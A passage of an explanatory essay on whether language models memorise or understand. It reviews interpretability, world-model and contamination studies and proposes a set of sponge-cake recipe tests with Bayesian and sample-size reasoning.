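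The indirect versions also require extra knowledge. To answer a question about "the raising agent that combines bicarbonate of soda with a dry acid", you have to recognise baking powder from the description. Even a well-informed person might do worse on such questions, but the experiment didn't include any people, so we can't tell how much worse. Reddy M and Karmakar nevertheless state that a model relying purely on reasoning would show no drop.

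Some of the figures are doubtful. The breakdown by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points for the same comparison, not 7.0, because its average for the original questions is higher. DeepSeek-R1 answered only 29.2 per cent of the original questions correctly, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. This is implausibly low for a strong reasoning model and may reflect a problem in how the researchers collected or read its answers.

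The researchers attribute the drops to memorisation partly because they could find a high proportion of the questions in law and ethics online, and these subjects had the largest drops (19.8 points each). But they based those proportions on related subjects such as accounting and philosophy, with only nine questions from each. Their search found the highest overall rate in science and mathematics, yet the drop for mathematics was only 5.1 points.

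Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence of memorisation. They hid one wrong option in each of 513 questions, told the models which option was correct, and asked for the missing text. On average, the models reproduced the exact text 14.2 per cent of the time. Some wrong options are easy to guess, such as the last of four combinations of "true" and "false", but knowing a subject usually doesn't determine the exact wording of a wrong answer. Reproducing the marmalade in a sponge recipe would be similar evidence, because knowing how to bake a sponge doesn't determine that ingredient.

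### Defining a concept and then using it

A model might correctly define creaming as beating butter and sugar together until pale and fluffy, then wrongly give an all-in-one recipe as an example. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of failure and named it after Potemkin villages, which were fronts with nothing behind them.

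They begin with why exams work for people. Let f be a person's interpretation of a concept, which classifies every relevant statement or example as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct interpretation. F_h contains all the interpretations that people actually hold, including mistaken ones. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

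A person who answers every question in S correctly understands the concept. But a language model's mistakes may lie outside F_h, so it could answer every question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding.

They used definitions as keystones and tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Each model then had to recognise examples of the concepts it had defined correctly, produce examples on request, and edit texts so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The models failed at producing examples 40 per cent of the time, and at editing just as often.

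The models were wrong in about 27.5 per cent of cases when recognising examples. The published failure rate is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate for this task so that 1 would correspond to guessing.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme. But when asked to complete such a poem, it supplied "soft" to rhyme with "out". When asked separately, it recognised that the two words don't rhyme. The researchers argue that no human would give this combination of answers.

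The researchers also measured how often models contradicted themselves. Each model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and later judged whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason, less than 2 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only about 2 per cent of the time but still failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks.

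Critics object that people can also recite a definition without being able to apply it. Students memorise definitions for exams, and Ryle's poor chess player could recite every piece of advice and still play badly. If such people exist, a correct definition does not guarantee understanding in humans either, and a model that fails in the same way may be making a mistake that humans also make.

Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this. They ran another analysis in which a model passed only if it defined a concept and also classified several examples correctly. Models that passed this stricter test did only modestly better on ten further questions. Using a single definition as the test therefore doesn't entirely explain the models' failures, although it is still unclear whether people who passed the stricter test would do much better.

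The most serious objection is that the study has no human baseline, so people might fail the same tasks. The researchers respond with examples of mistakes they think no human who understood the concept would make. This response is convincing for "soft" and "out", but less so for the psychology questions, in which models had to recognise biases in posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Hired experts supplied the correct answers, and an ordinary person who could define a bias might often disagree with them. A model's failure rate of 40 per cent would be much weaker evidence that it lacks understanding if people failed 35 per cent of the time than if they failed 5 per cent.

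### What a drop means

People's scores can also fall when a task becomes unfamiliar. If a tester gives both versions to people and models, the tester can calculate how much more the models lose:

$$\text{excess drop} = (M_{\text{familiar}} - M_{\text{changed}}) - (H_{\text{familiar}} - H_{\text{changed}})$$

In Han and McClelland's experiment, when the chess ranking put Presley above Einstein, the models' score fell from 79 to 73 and people's fell from 90 to 86. The models therefore dropped 2 points more than people did. Without the human scores, somebody might have attributed the models' whole 6-point drop to a weakness peculiar to models.

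If people do worse on the changed version of a task, that doesn't prove it is harder in itself. Most people have added decimal numbers since childhood and would make more mistakes in base 9, mainly because they lack practice, but we wouldn't conclude that they had never understood addition. A model can likewise rely on familiar procedures and still have some understanding of why they work, so a drop in its performance alone doesn't show that it was merely reciting.

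The kind of mistake a model makes can help distinguish the two explanations. A model that answers 89 to the base-9 sum has given the decimal answer, either from memory or because it missed the new rule. A model that answers 90 has carried correctly from the first column but not from the second, which looks more like a slip in a harder calculation. With the fast-acting powder, a model that says the cook can grease the tins after mixing in the powder has given the usual answer. One that says to grease them first but gets the timing wrong has at least taken the new rule into account.

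Testers can also compare changed versions that are about equally hard but not equally familiar. Wu and colleagues tested models on addition in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, and in bases 9 and 11, which are rare. Adding in base 8 is no harder in principle than adding in base 9, so a model that does much better in base 8 has probably benefited from seeing it more often. For the sponge, a tester could compare an egg-free version, which many websites discuss, with a less familiar change that needs as much adjustment.

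The result is ambiguous too if performance doesn't drop. Wu and colleagues don't claim that their changed versions were missing from the training data, and plenty of textbooks explain how to add in other bases. A model that correctly adapts a sponge recipe for high altitude may have worked out what lower air pressure does to the bubbles, or it may have memorised the advice from a baking website. Combining several changes makes memorisation a less likely explanation.

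## Looking inside the network and asking the model

One program might look up the flour for each size of tin in a table while another calculates it, like the imaginary LOOK-UP and EQUATION. If the table is correct, both programs give the same answers for those tins, but somebody who could read the code would see the difference. Trained networks can differ in the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to do the same sums in qualitatively different ways.

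A language model has no readable code of this kind, but researchers can measure and alter the activity inside an openly available model and see how its answers change. The most complete results so far have come from very small networks.

### A network that learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer network to add numbers modulo 113. Numbers in this arithmetic wrap around like the hours on a clock, with 0 coming after 112, so 55 + 71 is 13 instead of 126. There are 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained repeatedly on 30 per cent of them.

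The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on sums it had not been trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late improvement "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the trained network adds. It treats each number as a position on a circle, and with 113 numbers each step is about 3.19 degrees, so 55 is at 175.2 degrees and 71 at 226.2 degrees. Turning by both angles gives 401.4 degrees, a full turn plus 41.4 degrees, which is the position of 13. The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because going round the circle has the same effect.

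The network represents each position by its sine and cosine, and combines the two angles with a standard formula from trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c. In slightly simplified form, the score is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single circle with k = 1 would be too imprecise, because 12 and 14 would score 0.998, almost as much as 13. The network uses five circles instead, on which the numbers go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5, while 12 and 14 score about −2.

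The researchers checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Its predictions became much worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies, but the loss fell by 70 per cent when they kept only those five, so the rest of the output had been making the predictions worse.

### From memorising to calculating

The same kind of removal showed when the network changed its method. Taking the five frequencies out of its output on the training sums leaves mostly what it can do from memory. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network still improved on the training sums without these frequencies, so it was memorising the sums. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the frequencies did more and more harm because the network was replacing memory with calculation. The loss of the intact network hardly changed during this period on either the training sums or new ones. Its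 performance on new sums improved suddenly only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the memorised material disappeared.

A tester who tried new sums after 9,000 passes would have concluded that the network had only memorised its examples, even though much of the general method was already in place. Similarly, a language model that fails a what-if question about a sponge cake might have learned part of the right method but still rely more on memorised answers.

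The network changed its method partly because its training included a penalty on large weights, and calculating needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of sums. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks didn't grok. With enough training sums, they learned to do unseen sums at about the same time as the ones in their training data.

We can't assume that a chatbot learns about baking in this way, because baking depends on many approximate rules, whereas one exact rule covers every sum modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues also point out that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to this task. They add that larger models use more and larger circuits, which are groups of connected parts that carry out a calculation.

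### Removing memorised text from a larger model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate memorisation from other abilities in OLMo-2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights and public training text. They used the curvature of the loss, which describes how sharply the model's predictions get worse as its weights change. For a small change of size ε in a direction v, meaning a particular combination of changes to the weights, the loss of a trained model is roughly

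$$L(\theta + \varepsilon v) \approx L(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\, v^{\top} H v$$

H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and vᵀHv is the curvature in direction v.

Reciting a memorised passage depends on precise weights, so the loss on that passage curves sharply along some directions in weight space. These directions differ from one passage to the next, so their curvature is small when averaged over a large amount of text. The directions used for general abilities matter a little for every passage, so their average curvature is larger. In an invented example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one passage and 0 for 999 others has an average of 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 2 for all 1,000 passages has an average of 2.

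Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens and removed the flattest directions from parts of 3 of the model's 32 layers. After this edit, the model completed 3.4 per cent of a set of memorised passages exactly, down from 99.9 per cent. For well-known historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune the edit, the figure fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. The edit reduced other abilities much less.

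| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edit harmed recall but left reading mostly intact, whereas masking the retrieval heads of other models had roughly the opposite effect. These results suggest that models use partly different mechanisms for recall and reading. If the results carry over to recipes, an edited model might fail to recall that the marmalade sponge takes 215 g of flour but still copy the amount from a card.

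The model lost more accuracy on rare facts than on common ones. Its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent, while its accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. An unusual recipe from one blog would therefore probably be easier to remove than the standard quantities for a Victoria sponge.

The damage to arithmetic is harder to explain. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised such sums, or that exact calculation may need specialised machinery that the model uses for few other texts. They accept that flat directions could contain precise and sophisticated structure. So even if the edit stopped a model from scaling a recipe to a larger tin, the model might have been calculating the quantities before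 the edit.

Curvature may not be essential for finding the memorised material, either. The researchers tried a standard method that ranks directions by how strongly the weights act along them, without using the loss. It reduced exact recitation to 3.0 per cent for the passages and 17.5 per cent for the quotations, almost the same rates as the main method.

The method also deals with memorisation in aggregate, so it can't establish whether a model memorised one particular recipe. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for image generators. A related measure of curvature indicated when a model had begun to memorise but did not reflect how many copies of a particular image were in the training data. For single images, the paper instead uses a form of counterfactual memorisation.

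### A record of what is in the bowl

A cook who understands a recipe keeps track of the kitchen, and a model might have an internal record that does the same job. The clearest evidence for such records comes from a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. As Beckmann and Queloz explain, researchers looked for its record of the board with probes, which are simple programs trained to read information from a network's activity. A linear probe calculates

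$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + b$$

where x is the list of activity values, and w and b are numbers that the probe has learned. A positive score means that the feature is present, such as a disc on a certain square. With one set of probes for each of the 64 squares, the researchers could read the whole board almost perfectly.

A probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. The researchers therefore changed the model's internal record of a disc, and the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Late in the game the model seemed to rely less on this record, perhaps because simpler rules were enough by then.

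In an equivalent experiment for the sponge, researchers would look inside the network for a record of whether the eggs are in the bowl. After the step that adds the eggs, they could change the record to "no eggs" without changing the text. If the model then wrote an instruction to add eggs, it would be using the record.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons for caution. The researchers trained models on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The models chose a legal next turn nearly 100 per cent of the time and usually found the shortest route, and their internal activity seemed to contain the taxi's location. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' routes, it had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The models' route-finding also broke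 down when the taxi had to make detours.

Checking one step at a time can miss such problems. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full. Similarly, "heat the oven" is an acceptable next step at almost any point before the baking, so writing it is little evidence that a model is tracking what is in the bowl.

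They propose looking at longer continuations. If the steps s lead to a state q, a model m with a correct picture of the world W should satisfy

$$L^m(s) = L^W(q)$$

where L^W(q) contains every continuation that is possible from that state, and L^m(s) contains those that the model could produce. Greasing the tins before or after beating the butter leaves the kitchen in the same state, so the model should allow the same continuations in both cases. A batter with eggs and one without may both continue with folding in the flour, but the continuations must differ somewhere later.

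A model gives almost every continuation some probability, so the tester has to choose a minimum probability that counts, and the result can depend on that choice. Vafa and colleagues tried several values. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that works without one and warns that probes may wrongly suggest that an internal model is sound.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) repeatedly fits a model to small artificial datasets that follow known rules, then examines how the model extrapolates from them. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics from the orbits of planets should favour extrapolations that obey it. For a sponge recipe, the data might give the cake's height with one, two and three teaspoons of baking powder. A model that had learned why cakes sink should predict that adding more will eventually make the cake collapse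 rather than keep making it taller.

The taxi models learned only from directions, while a chatbot's training text also includes explanations of why cakes sink. Their failure shows that a model can predict the next step well without having a coherent picture of the situation, but it leaves open whether larger models have one.

### General methods beside shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz treat the modular addition circuit as an example of principled understanding, the highest of their tiers. The circuit replaces thousands of separate sums with one mechanism, handles new sums, and relies on true mathematical relations. They argue that it meets philosophers' main conditions for explanatory understanding.

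But the network can't explain its method or adapt it to a clock with a different number of hours, so by some of the same philosophers' standards it understands very little. Beckmann and Queloz partly agree. They call the network's understanding crystallised, because the circuit stops changing when training ends, and distinguish it from the fluid understanding needed to find a new principle while answering. A model might have a circuit for scaling recipes but be unable to work out what changes a new kind of baking powder requires.

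Large models also rarely rely on a single mechanism. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the total is around 92, while others compute that its last digit is 5 and its last two digits are 95. Together they give 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this a motley mix of mechanisms, and compare such a model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work separately. They cite Merullo and colleagues' results as evidence for this mix.

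These mechanisms can also conflict. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can outweigh it, so a model is less likely to accept a valid argument if the premises are absurd. Similarly, a model asked about a cake made with six teaspoons of baking powder might have a mechanism that correctly predicts the cake will sink, but a stronger association between baking powder and rising could lead it to answer that the cake will rise.

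Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we cannot tell from a model's behaviour, even when it succeeds broadly, whether it uses a few general mechanisms or many shallow ones. Behaviour can't prove which it uses, but success on hundreds of unfamiliar combinations of changes would still be evidence of general mechanisms. People use shortcuts too, though Beckmann and Queloz think people can also override them and look for simpler explanations.

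Nobody seems to have traced a whole recipe through a model in this way. A sponge recipe has a few hundred tokens, compared with one for the answer to a sum modulo 113, and each token could come from a different mixture of memory, copying and calculation. Researchers at Anthropic have developed tools that automatically extract circuits from larger models, one prompt at a time. It would be more realistic to trace a single choice, such as why a model writes "two teaspoons" after "baking powder".

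### Asking where the recipe came from

Users can't do any of this with a commercial chatbot, but they can ask it where it got the recipe. If the recipe came from a page in the context window, the model can name the page and quote the line, and the user can check both. If it came from the weights, the model has no list of sources, because training changes the weights without recording which page caused each change. The model may write "adapted from Mary Berry" only because recipe writers often include phrases like that.

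Models may have some internal information about what they know. Beckmann and Queloz mention research that found signs of how confident a model is in its answer, or in its knowledge of a person or thing. They describe these signals as scattered and isolated checks. Such a signal might help a model recognise a familiar recipe, but the recipe could be familiar because the model memorised one page or because it has learned a lot about sponge cakes.

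In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale examined whether memorised solutions inflate a model's estimate of its own ability. Four models wrote problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that they were confident they could solve, then confirmed their confidence in a second step. Kale then replaced technical terms with equivalent ones, translated the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and changed the numbers by about 15 per cent. Experts removed any problems that these changes had made harder.

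The models could answer an altered problem or reject it as beyond their ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 46 per cent, Mistral Large 58 per cent, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 79 per cent each. Kale concludes that the models had based their original confidence on memorised solutions. By the same reasoning, a chatbot might claim it can adapt any sponge recipe because it has memorised one.

The figures show that the models' claims were inconsistent, but they don't establish the cause. Kale didn't measure whether the models had memorised the original problems. The models also judged the two versions under different prompts, and only the later prompt offered the choice between answering a problem and rejecting it, which may have encouraged rejections. If a model could solve both versions, its mistake was to underestimate its ability on the altered one. The study didn't compare the models' confidence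 with their success at solving the problems, so it can't show that their confidence on the originals was inflated. All four models are also well behind current ones.

To test a model's reports about its sources directly, researchers would need recipes whose source they already know. They could train an open model on one invented recipe, put another in its prompt, and ask it where each came from. The conversation might reveal the source, so correct answers alone would not show that the model can observe its own workings. The researchers should show the same conversation to a second model that has never trained on either recipe. If the second model identifies the sources equally well, the first model's answers are no evidence of introspection.

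## A set of tests for one cake recipe, worked through

Anyone with a chatbot and two recipe cards can try these methods on a single cake. One card has the two-teaspoon Victoria sponge, which the model has almost certainly trained on in some version. The other has an invented recipe, Tuesday sponge, with 235 g of self-raising flour, 210 g of butter, 190 g of sugar, four eggs, two teaspoons of baking powder and a spoonful of cold tea. The tester should search the web to check that nobody has published the invented recipe, and bake it once, because a recipe that fails is a poor basis for questions about why cakes rise.

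The table lists the predicted answers for a model that uses only one route. Real models mix routes, and nobody appears to have run these tests as a set.

| Test | A model that only recites | A model that only copies | A model that understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for each recipe without its card | Gives the Victoria sponge but not the Tuesday sponge | Gives neither | Gives a workable sponge, but can't know about the tea |
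| Print 2 tablespoons of baking powder instead of 2 teaspoons | Writes 2 teaspoons without comment | Writes 2 tablespoons | Questions the amount and explains why |
| Print 2 tablespoons in a recipe for three times as much cake | Writes 2 teaspoons | Writes 2 tablespoons | Writes 2 tablespoons and can justify it |
| Move from 20 cm to 25 cm tins | Is right if it has stored a tin chart | Keeps 225 g of flour | Uses about 350 g, and copes with unusual tins |
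| Explain a sunken cake from three clues | Gives the usual list of causes | Repeats the clues | Names the cause that fits all three |
| Replace the baking powder with an invented one | Keeps the usual method | Repeats the powder's properties but keeps the usual method | Changes the steps that the properties affect |

### With and without the card

Each prompt needs a new conversation with web search and saved notes switched off. A tester who uses a company's programming interface can also check for hidden text. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026), a study of how models apply flawed grading schemes, did this by asking each model to list its instructions and running a detector for five phrases from the researchers' own standing instructions. The researchers also planted those phrases to test the detector. Ordinary requests used 388 to 451 input tokens, and planting the instructions added at least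 9,966. If a one-line question about cake registers as several thousand tokens, the window contains other text.

Most models should reproduce either recipe when the card is in the prompt. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that even strong models can fail to copy exactly over thousands of tokens, but a recipe card has only a few hundred. If the model mentions cold tea when asked for Tuesday sponge without the card, the recipe has leaked from somewhere.

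### Two tablespoons of baking powder

A tablespoon holds three teaspoons, so the misprint triples the baking powder. The model may copy the amount, silently change it back to two teaspoons, or point out the mistake. Silent correction is the hardest result to interpret, because it can come from either recitation or understanding.

Repeating the misprint on the Tuesday card helps distinguish memory from general knowledge, because no stored copy of that recipe exists. A model that corrects the amount to two teaspoons must be using general knowledge of cakes, though this may be no more than the usual ratio of baking powder to flour.

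Tripling the recipe gives a better check. The larger cake needs 675 g each of flour, butter and sugar, 12 eggs and six teaspoons of baking powder. Six teaspoons is exactly two tablespoons, so "two tablespoons", which was wrong in the small recipe, is now correct. A model that changes it to two teaspoons has probably reacted to the wording, while one that corrects the small recipe and leaves the large one unchanged has at least related the amount of powder to the other ingredients.

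*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found that models followed incorrect documents less often as the errors grew. The study multiplied numbers in documents about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records by factors from 0.1 to 10. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 31.3 per cent.

In one example, the maximum daily dose of a drug is 30 mg. GPT-4o accepted a false figure of 45 mg. It rejected 300 mg but answered 20 mg, the same wrong answer it had given without any document. A model can therefore reject an implausible number and replace it with a wrong one from its weights. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may balance the two sources differently, but the same thing could happen with a recipe. The tester should record the amount the model writes as well as whether it rejects the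 misprint.

The wording of the request also affects the result. "Copy this recipe exactly" gives the model a good reason to keep the tablespoons, and "check this recipe for mistakes" tells it to look for a problem. A neutral request, such as "write this out for my kitchen wall", shows what it does without either instruction. Even an explicit instruction may not stop the model from making corrections. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), two small models transcribed images of documents with deliberately garbled words. Telling them not to correct anything reduced the extra errors by roughly 30 to 50 per cent, but the models also made slightly more mistakes on clean documents. The tester should therefore try every wording on a correct card as well, to find out how often the model objects when nothing is wrong.

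An explanation is better evidence of understanding than a correction without one, but a model could recite the explanation too, because many baking websites mention that too much baking powder makes cakes collapse.

### A larger tin

The correct scaling factor for 25 cm tins is the ratio of the areas, (25/20)² or 1.5625, which gives about 352 g of flour. Scaling by the diameter gives a factor of 1.25, or 281 g, and the cake would be a fifth shallower. The tester can work out such wrong answers in advance and use them to help identify the model's mistake. The prompts in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a study that trained models on false answers, include a useful list of natural mistakes in cooking questions, such as scaling by the wrong factor and converting with the ratio for a neighbouring unit.

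Comparing the quantities with one another also helps. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) asks a model for each property of an ingredient several times, then checks that the answers are consistent. In the tin test, the flour, butter, sugar, eggs and baking powder should all increase by about the same factor. If only the baking powder stays the same, at two teaspoons, the model may have calculated the other quantities and recited that one.

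This test is weak because many websites have charts for converting between tins, and 20 cm and 25 cm are common sizes. A less familiar question would be how much mixture the cook needs for five 13 cm tins instead of two 20 cm ones. The answer is about 1.06 times as much, since 5 × 13² is 845 and 2 × 20² is 800. A chart is unlikely to include that, but a model could get it right by knowing how to calculate the area of a circle, without knowing anything about cake.

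### A sunken cake

Suppose the cook opened the oven door after 10 minutes, but the cake kept rising. It was still level when it came out after 25 minutes. It then sank on the counter, and the middle was wet.

The cake most likely sank because it came out of the oven before the middle had set. It kept rising after the cook opened the oven door, which counts against the popular explanation that opening the door was the cause. Too much baking powder would more likely have made it sink while it was still in the oven. A model that has memorised a page on why cakes sink could list all three causes and so include the right one. The tester should therefore ask for a single cause and for the clue that counts against each of the others.

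A model may still choose the right cause without using the clues. Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, describes this happening in a well-known test of common sense. In one question, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase "because it's too small", and the model has to say what is too small. By 2020, language models were answering more than 90 per cent of such questions correctly. Researchers then removed the part of each sentence that made the question answerable, and the models still chose the expected answer more often than chance. Some answers were easy to guess from word associations.

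The equivalent control is to tell the model only that a cake sank. If it blames early removal without the clues, the same answer with them is weak evidence that it used them. The tester should also change the clues to point to a different cause. A cake that sank in the oven after 17 minutes, with the door shut, and was dry and full of large holes probably had too much baking powder. Changing the diagnosis when the clues change is stronger evidence of understanding than getting a single case right.

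Nwadike and colleagues recommend judging a model's written reasoning by its validity (whether the steps are correct) and its faithfulness (whether they reflect how the model reached its answer). The model's explanation of the wet middle could be valid yet have played no part in its diagnosis. Changing the clues is a partial check on faithfulness.

### A raising agent that does not exist

Websites can't contain instructions for a powder that the tester has just invented. The prompt might introduce it as "the new powder", since a strange name could make the text harder for the model to follow, and give three properties:

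- Two teaspoons are enough to raise this cake when the cook uses plain flour.
- It gives off no gas below 60 °C.
- Fat stops it from working unless it has already dissolved in something watery.

The model then has to rewrite the method. In the usual method, the cook folds the baking powder into the butter mixture with the flour, where much of the new powder would meet fat before it dissolved. The cook should stir it into the beaten eggs instead. The filled tins can also wait on the counter without the powder losing any gas, whereas the usual advice is to put the cake in the oven straight away. (Some of the air from the beating may still escape, and a good answer might mention that.)

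Two further questions, about a cook who has only self-raising flour, test whether the model can combine these properties with what it knows about cakes. The model should answer that the tins need to go straight into the oven, because the raising agent in the flour starts working when it gets wet, and that the cook should use less of the new powder.

The other question changes 60 °C to 120 °C. The powder would then do almost nothing in the moist middle of the cake, which stays at around 100 °C or below even in a 180 °C oven. A model that compares 120 °C with the oven temperature will get this wrong.

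This is the strongest of the tests, but it requires careful reading as well as knowledge of baking. As with the fast-acting powder, the tester should first ask simple questions to check that the model has read the properties correctly. Parts of the answer have precedents, since some old recipes dissolve bicarbonate of soda in milk. A right answer still makes recitation much less likely, because the model has to choose the precedent that suits these properties.

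### How the evidence adds up

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the results. Let U be the hypothesis that the model answers questions about this cake from understanding, and R the hypothesis that it recites. After a result E, the odds are

$$\frac{P(U \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid U)}{P(E \mid R)}$$

The following probabilities are invented. Suppose a model that understands has a 0.8 chance of passing the tin test, and a model that recites has a 0.6 chance because it may have stored a chart. Passing multiplies the odds of understanding by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3. If both hypotheses were equally likely before the test, the probability of understanding rises from 50 to only 57 per cent.

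For the invented powder test, suppose the chances of passing are 0.8 and 0.1. Passing then multiplies the odds by 8, so a model that passes both tests reaches odds of about 10.7 to 1, a probability of 91 per cent. If it passes the tin test but fails the powder test, the failure multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, and the probability falls to about 23 per cent.

The misprint test has three possible outcomes, and each needs its own pair of probabilities.

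| Outcome | If the model understands | If the model recites | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies 2 tablespoons | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Silently writes 2 teaspoons | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Explains the mistake | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

With these numbers, copying the misprint changes nothing, and silently correcting it counts slightly against understanding. Someone who expects a model that understands baking to usually correct mistakes without comment would choose different numbers and could reach the opposite conclusion. Writing the numbers down at least shows what the disagreement is about.

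A tester can multiply the results together only if the tests are independent under each hypothesis. A model that has stored the chart will probably pass all ten of a set of questions about common tin sizes, so the last nine add very little. Multiplying the odds by 1.33¹⁰, or about 18, would therefore overstate the evidence. A tester learns more by asking one question of each kind than by asking ten similar ones.

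Researchers could replace some of the invented probabilities with measurements. They could train an open model on a recipe until the model recites it, then measure how often the model passes each test. They could also test people who had memorised the card but never baked. If those people did as well as experienced bakers on the tin test, the test would be a poor way to distinguish recitation from understanding in people, and researchers would have little reason to trust it for models.

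### How many recipes a comparison needs

A tester who wants to know whether models do better with familiar recipes than with invented ones needs many recipes of each kind. Suppose the true success rates are 90 and 75 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number in each group should be about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.75 \times 0.25\,]}{(0.9 - 0.75)^2} \approx 97$$

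That requires about 100 familiar recipes and 100 invented ones. If the rates were 90 and 85 per cent, each group would need about 680 recipes.

Repeated runs of one recipe show how much the answers vary by chance, but they don't replace testing more recipes, because a model that has memorised one sponge will tend to do well on it every time. With 20 recipes, five runs of each, and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same recipe, the 100 answers carry about as much information as 100/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 33, independent ones. The tester should also keep every answer, because choosing the best of five, as Kvapil and Fajčík did, would inflate the success rate.

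Comparing two wordings of a request takes fewer recipes, because each recipe can be tested with both. Suppose a tester prints the misprint on 100 different sponge cards, and changing the wording improves the answer for 12 cards, worsens it for 3 and makes no difference for the other 85. If the wording had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5 per cent of the time. *One Scale, Four Texts* used this kind of paired test and found that an added instruction made no difference to silent repairs. But it had only 13 flaws to compare, so a difference could have been significant only if the results for at least six had changed, nearly all in the same direction.

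Writing hundreds of questions by hand is slow. *Knowingly Wrong* used GPT-4.1 to write them from published recipes, with tasks on scaling, unit conversion, substitution, cooking time and yield. Ivanova warns that a model may write questions that resemble its training data or are unusually easy for it to answer. She has similar doubts about using models to mark answers, since the marker may have trouble with the same questions as the model under test. Experienced bakers should check a good share of the questions and the marks.

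### Recipes published after the training ended

Instead of inventing recipes, a tester could use ones newer than the model's training data, which might seem easier. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) examine a similar idea in finance, where researchers ask models to "forecast" past economic figures. A model that trained on those figures can forecast them well by remembering them.

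Telling the model to ignore what it knew didn't help. The researchers instructed GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, to disregard everything after 2010, and asked it whether quarterly economic growth in the United States had exceeded 2.5 per cent. It was right 97.6 per cent of the time for quarters before the 2010 cutoff and 98 per cent of the time for quarters after it. For the few quarters after October 2023, it was right 40 per cent of the time. Telling a model to "work this cake out without using any recipe you remember" is therefore no substitute for giving it a new recipe.

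Some researchers test a model mainly on old data and add a small sample from after the cutoff. If the two success rates don't differ significantly, they conclude that memorisation made no difference. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show why this is a mistake. When the old sample is much larger than the new one, the standard error of the difference depends almost entirely on the new one:

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{new}}(1 - p_{\text{new}})}{n_{\text{new}}}}, \qquad \text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\text{SE}} - 1.645\right)$$

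Here p_new is the success rate on the new data, n_new is the number of new cases, and Δ is the true difference between the rates. Power is the chance of detecting that difference with a one-sided test, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x.

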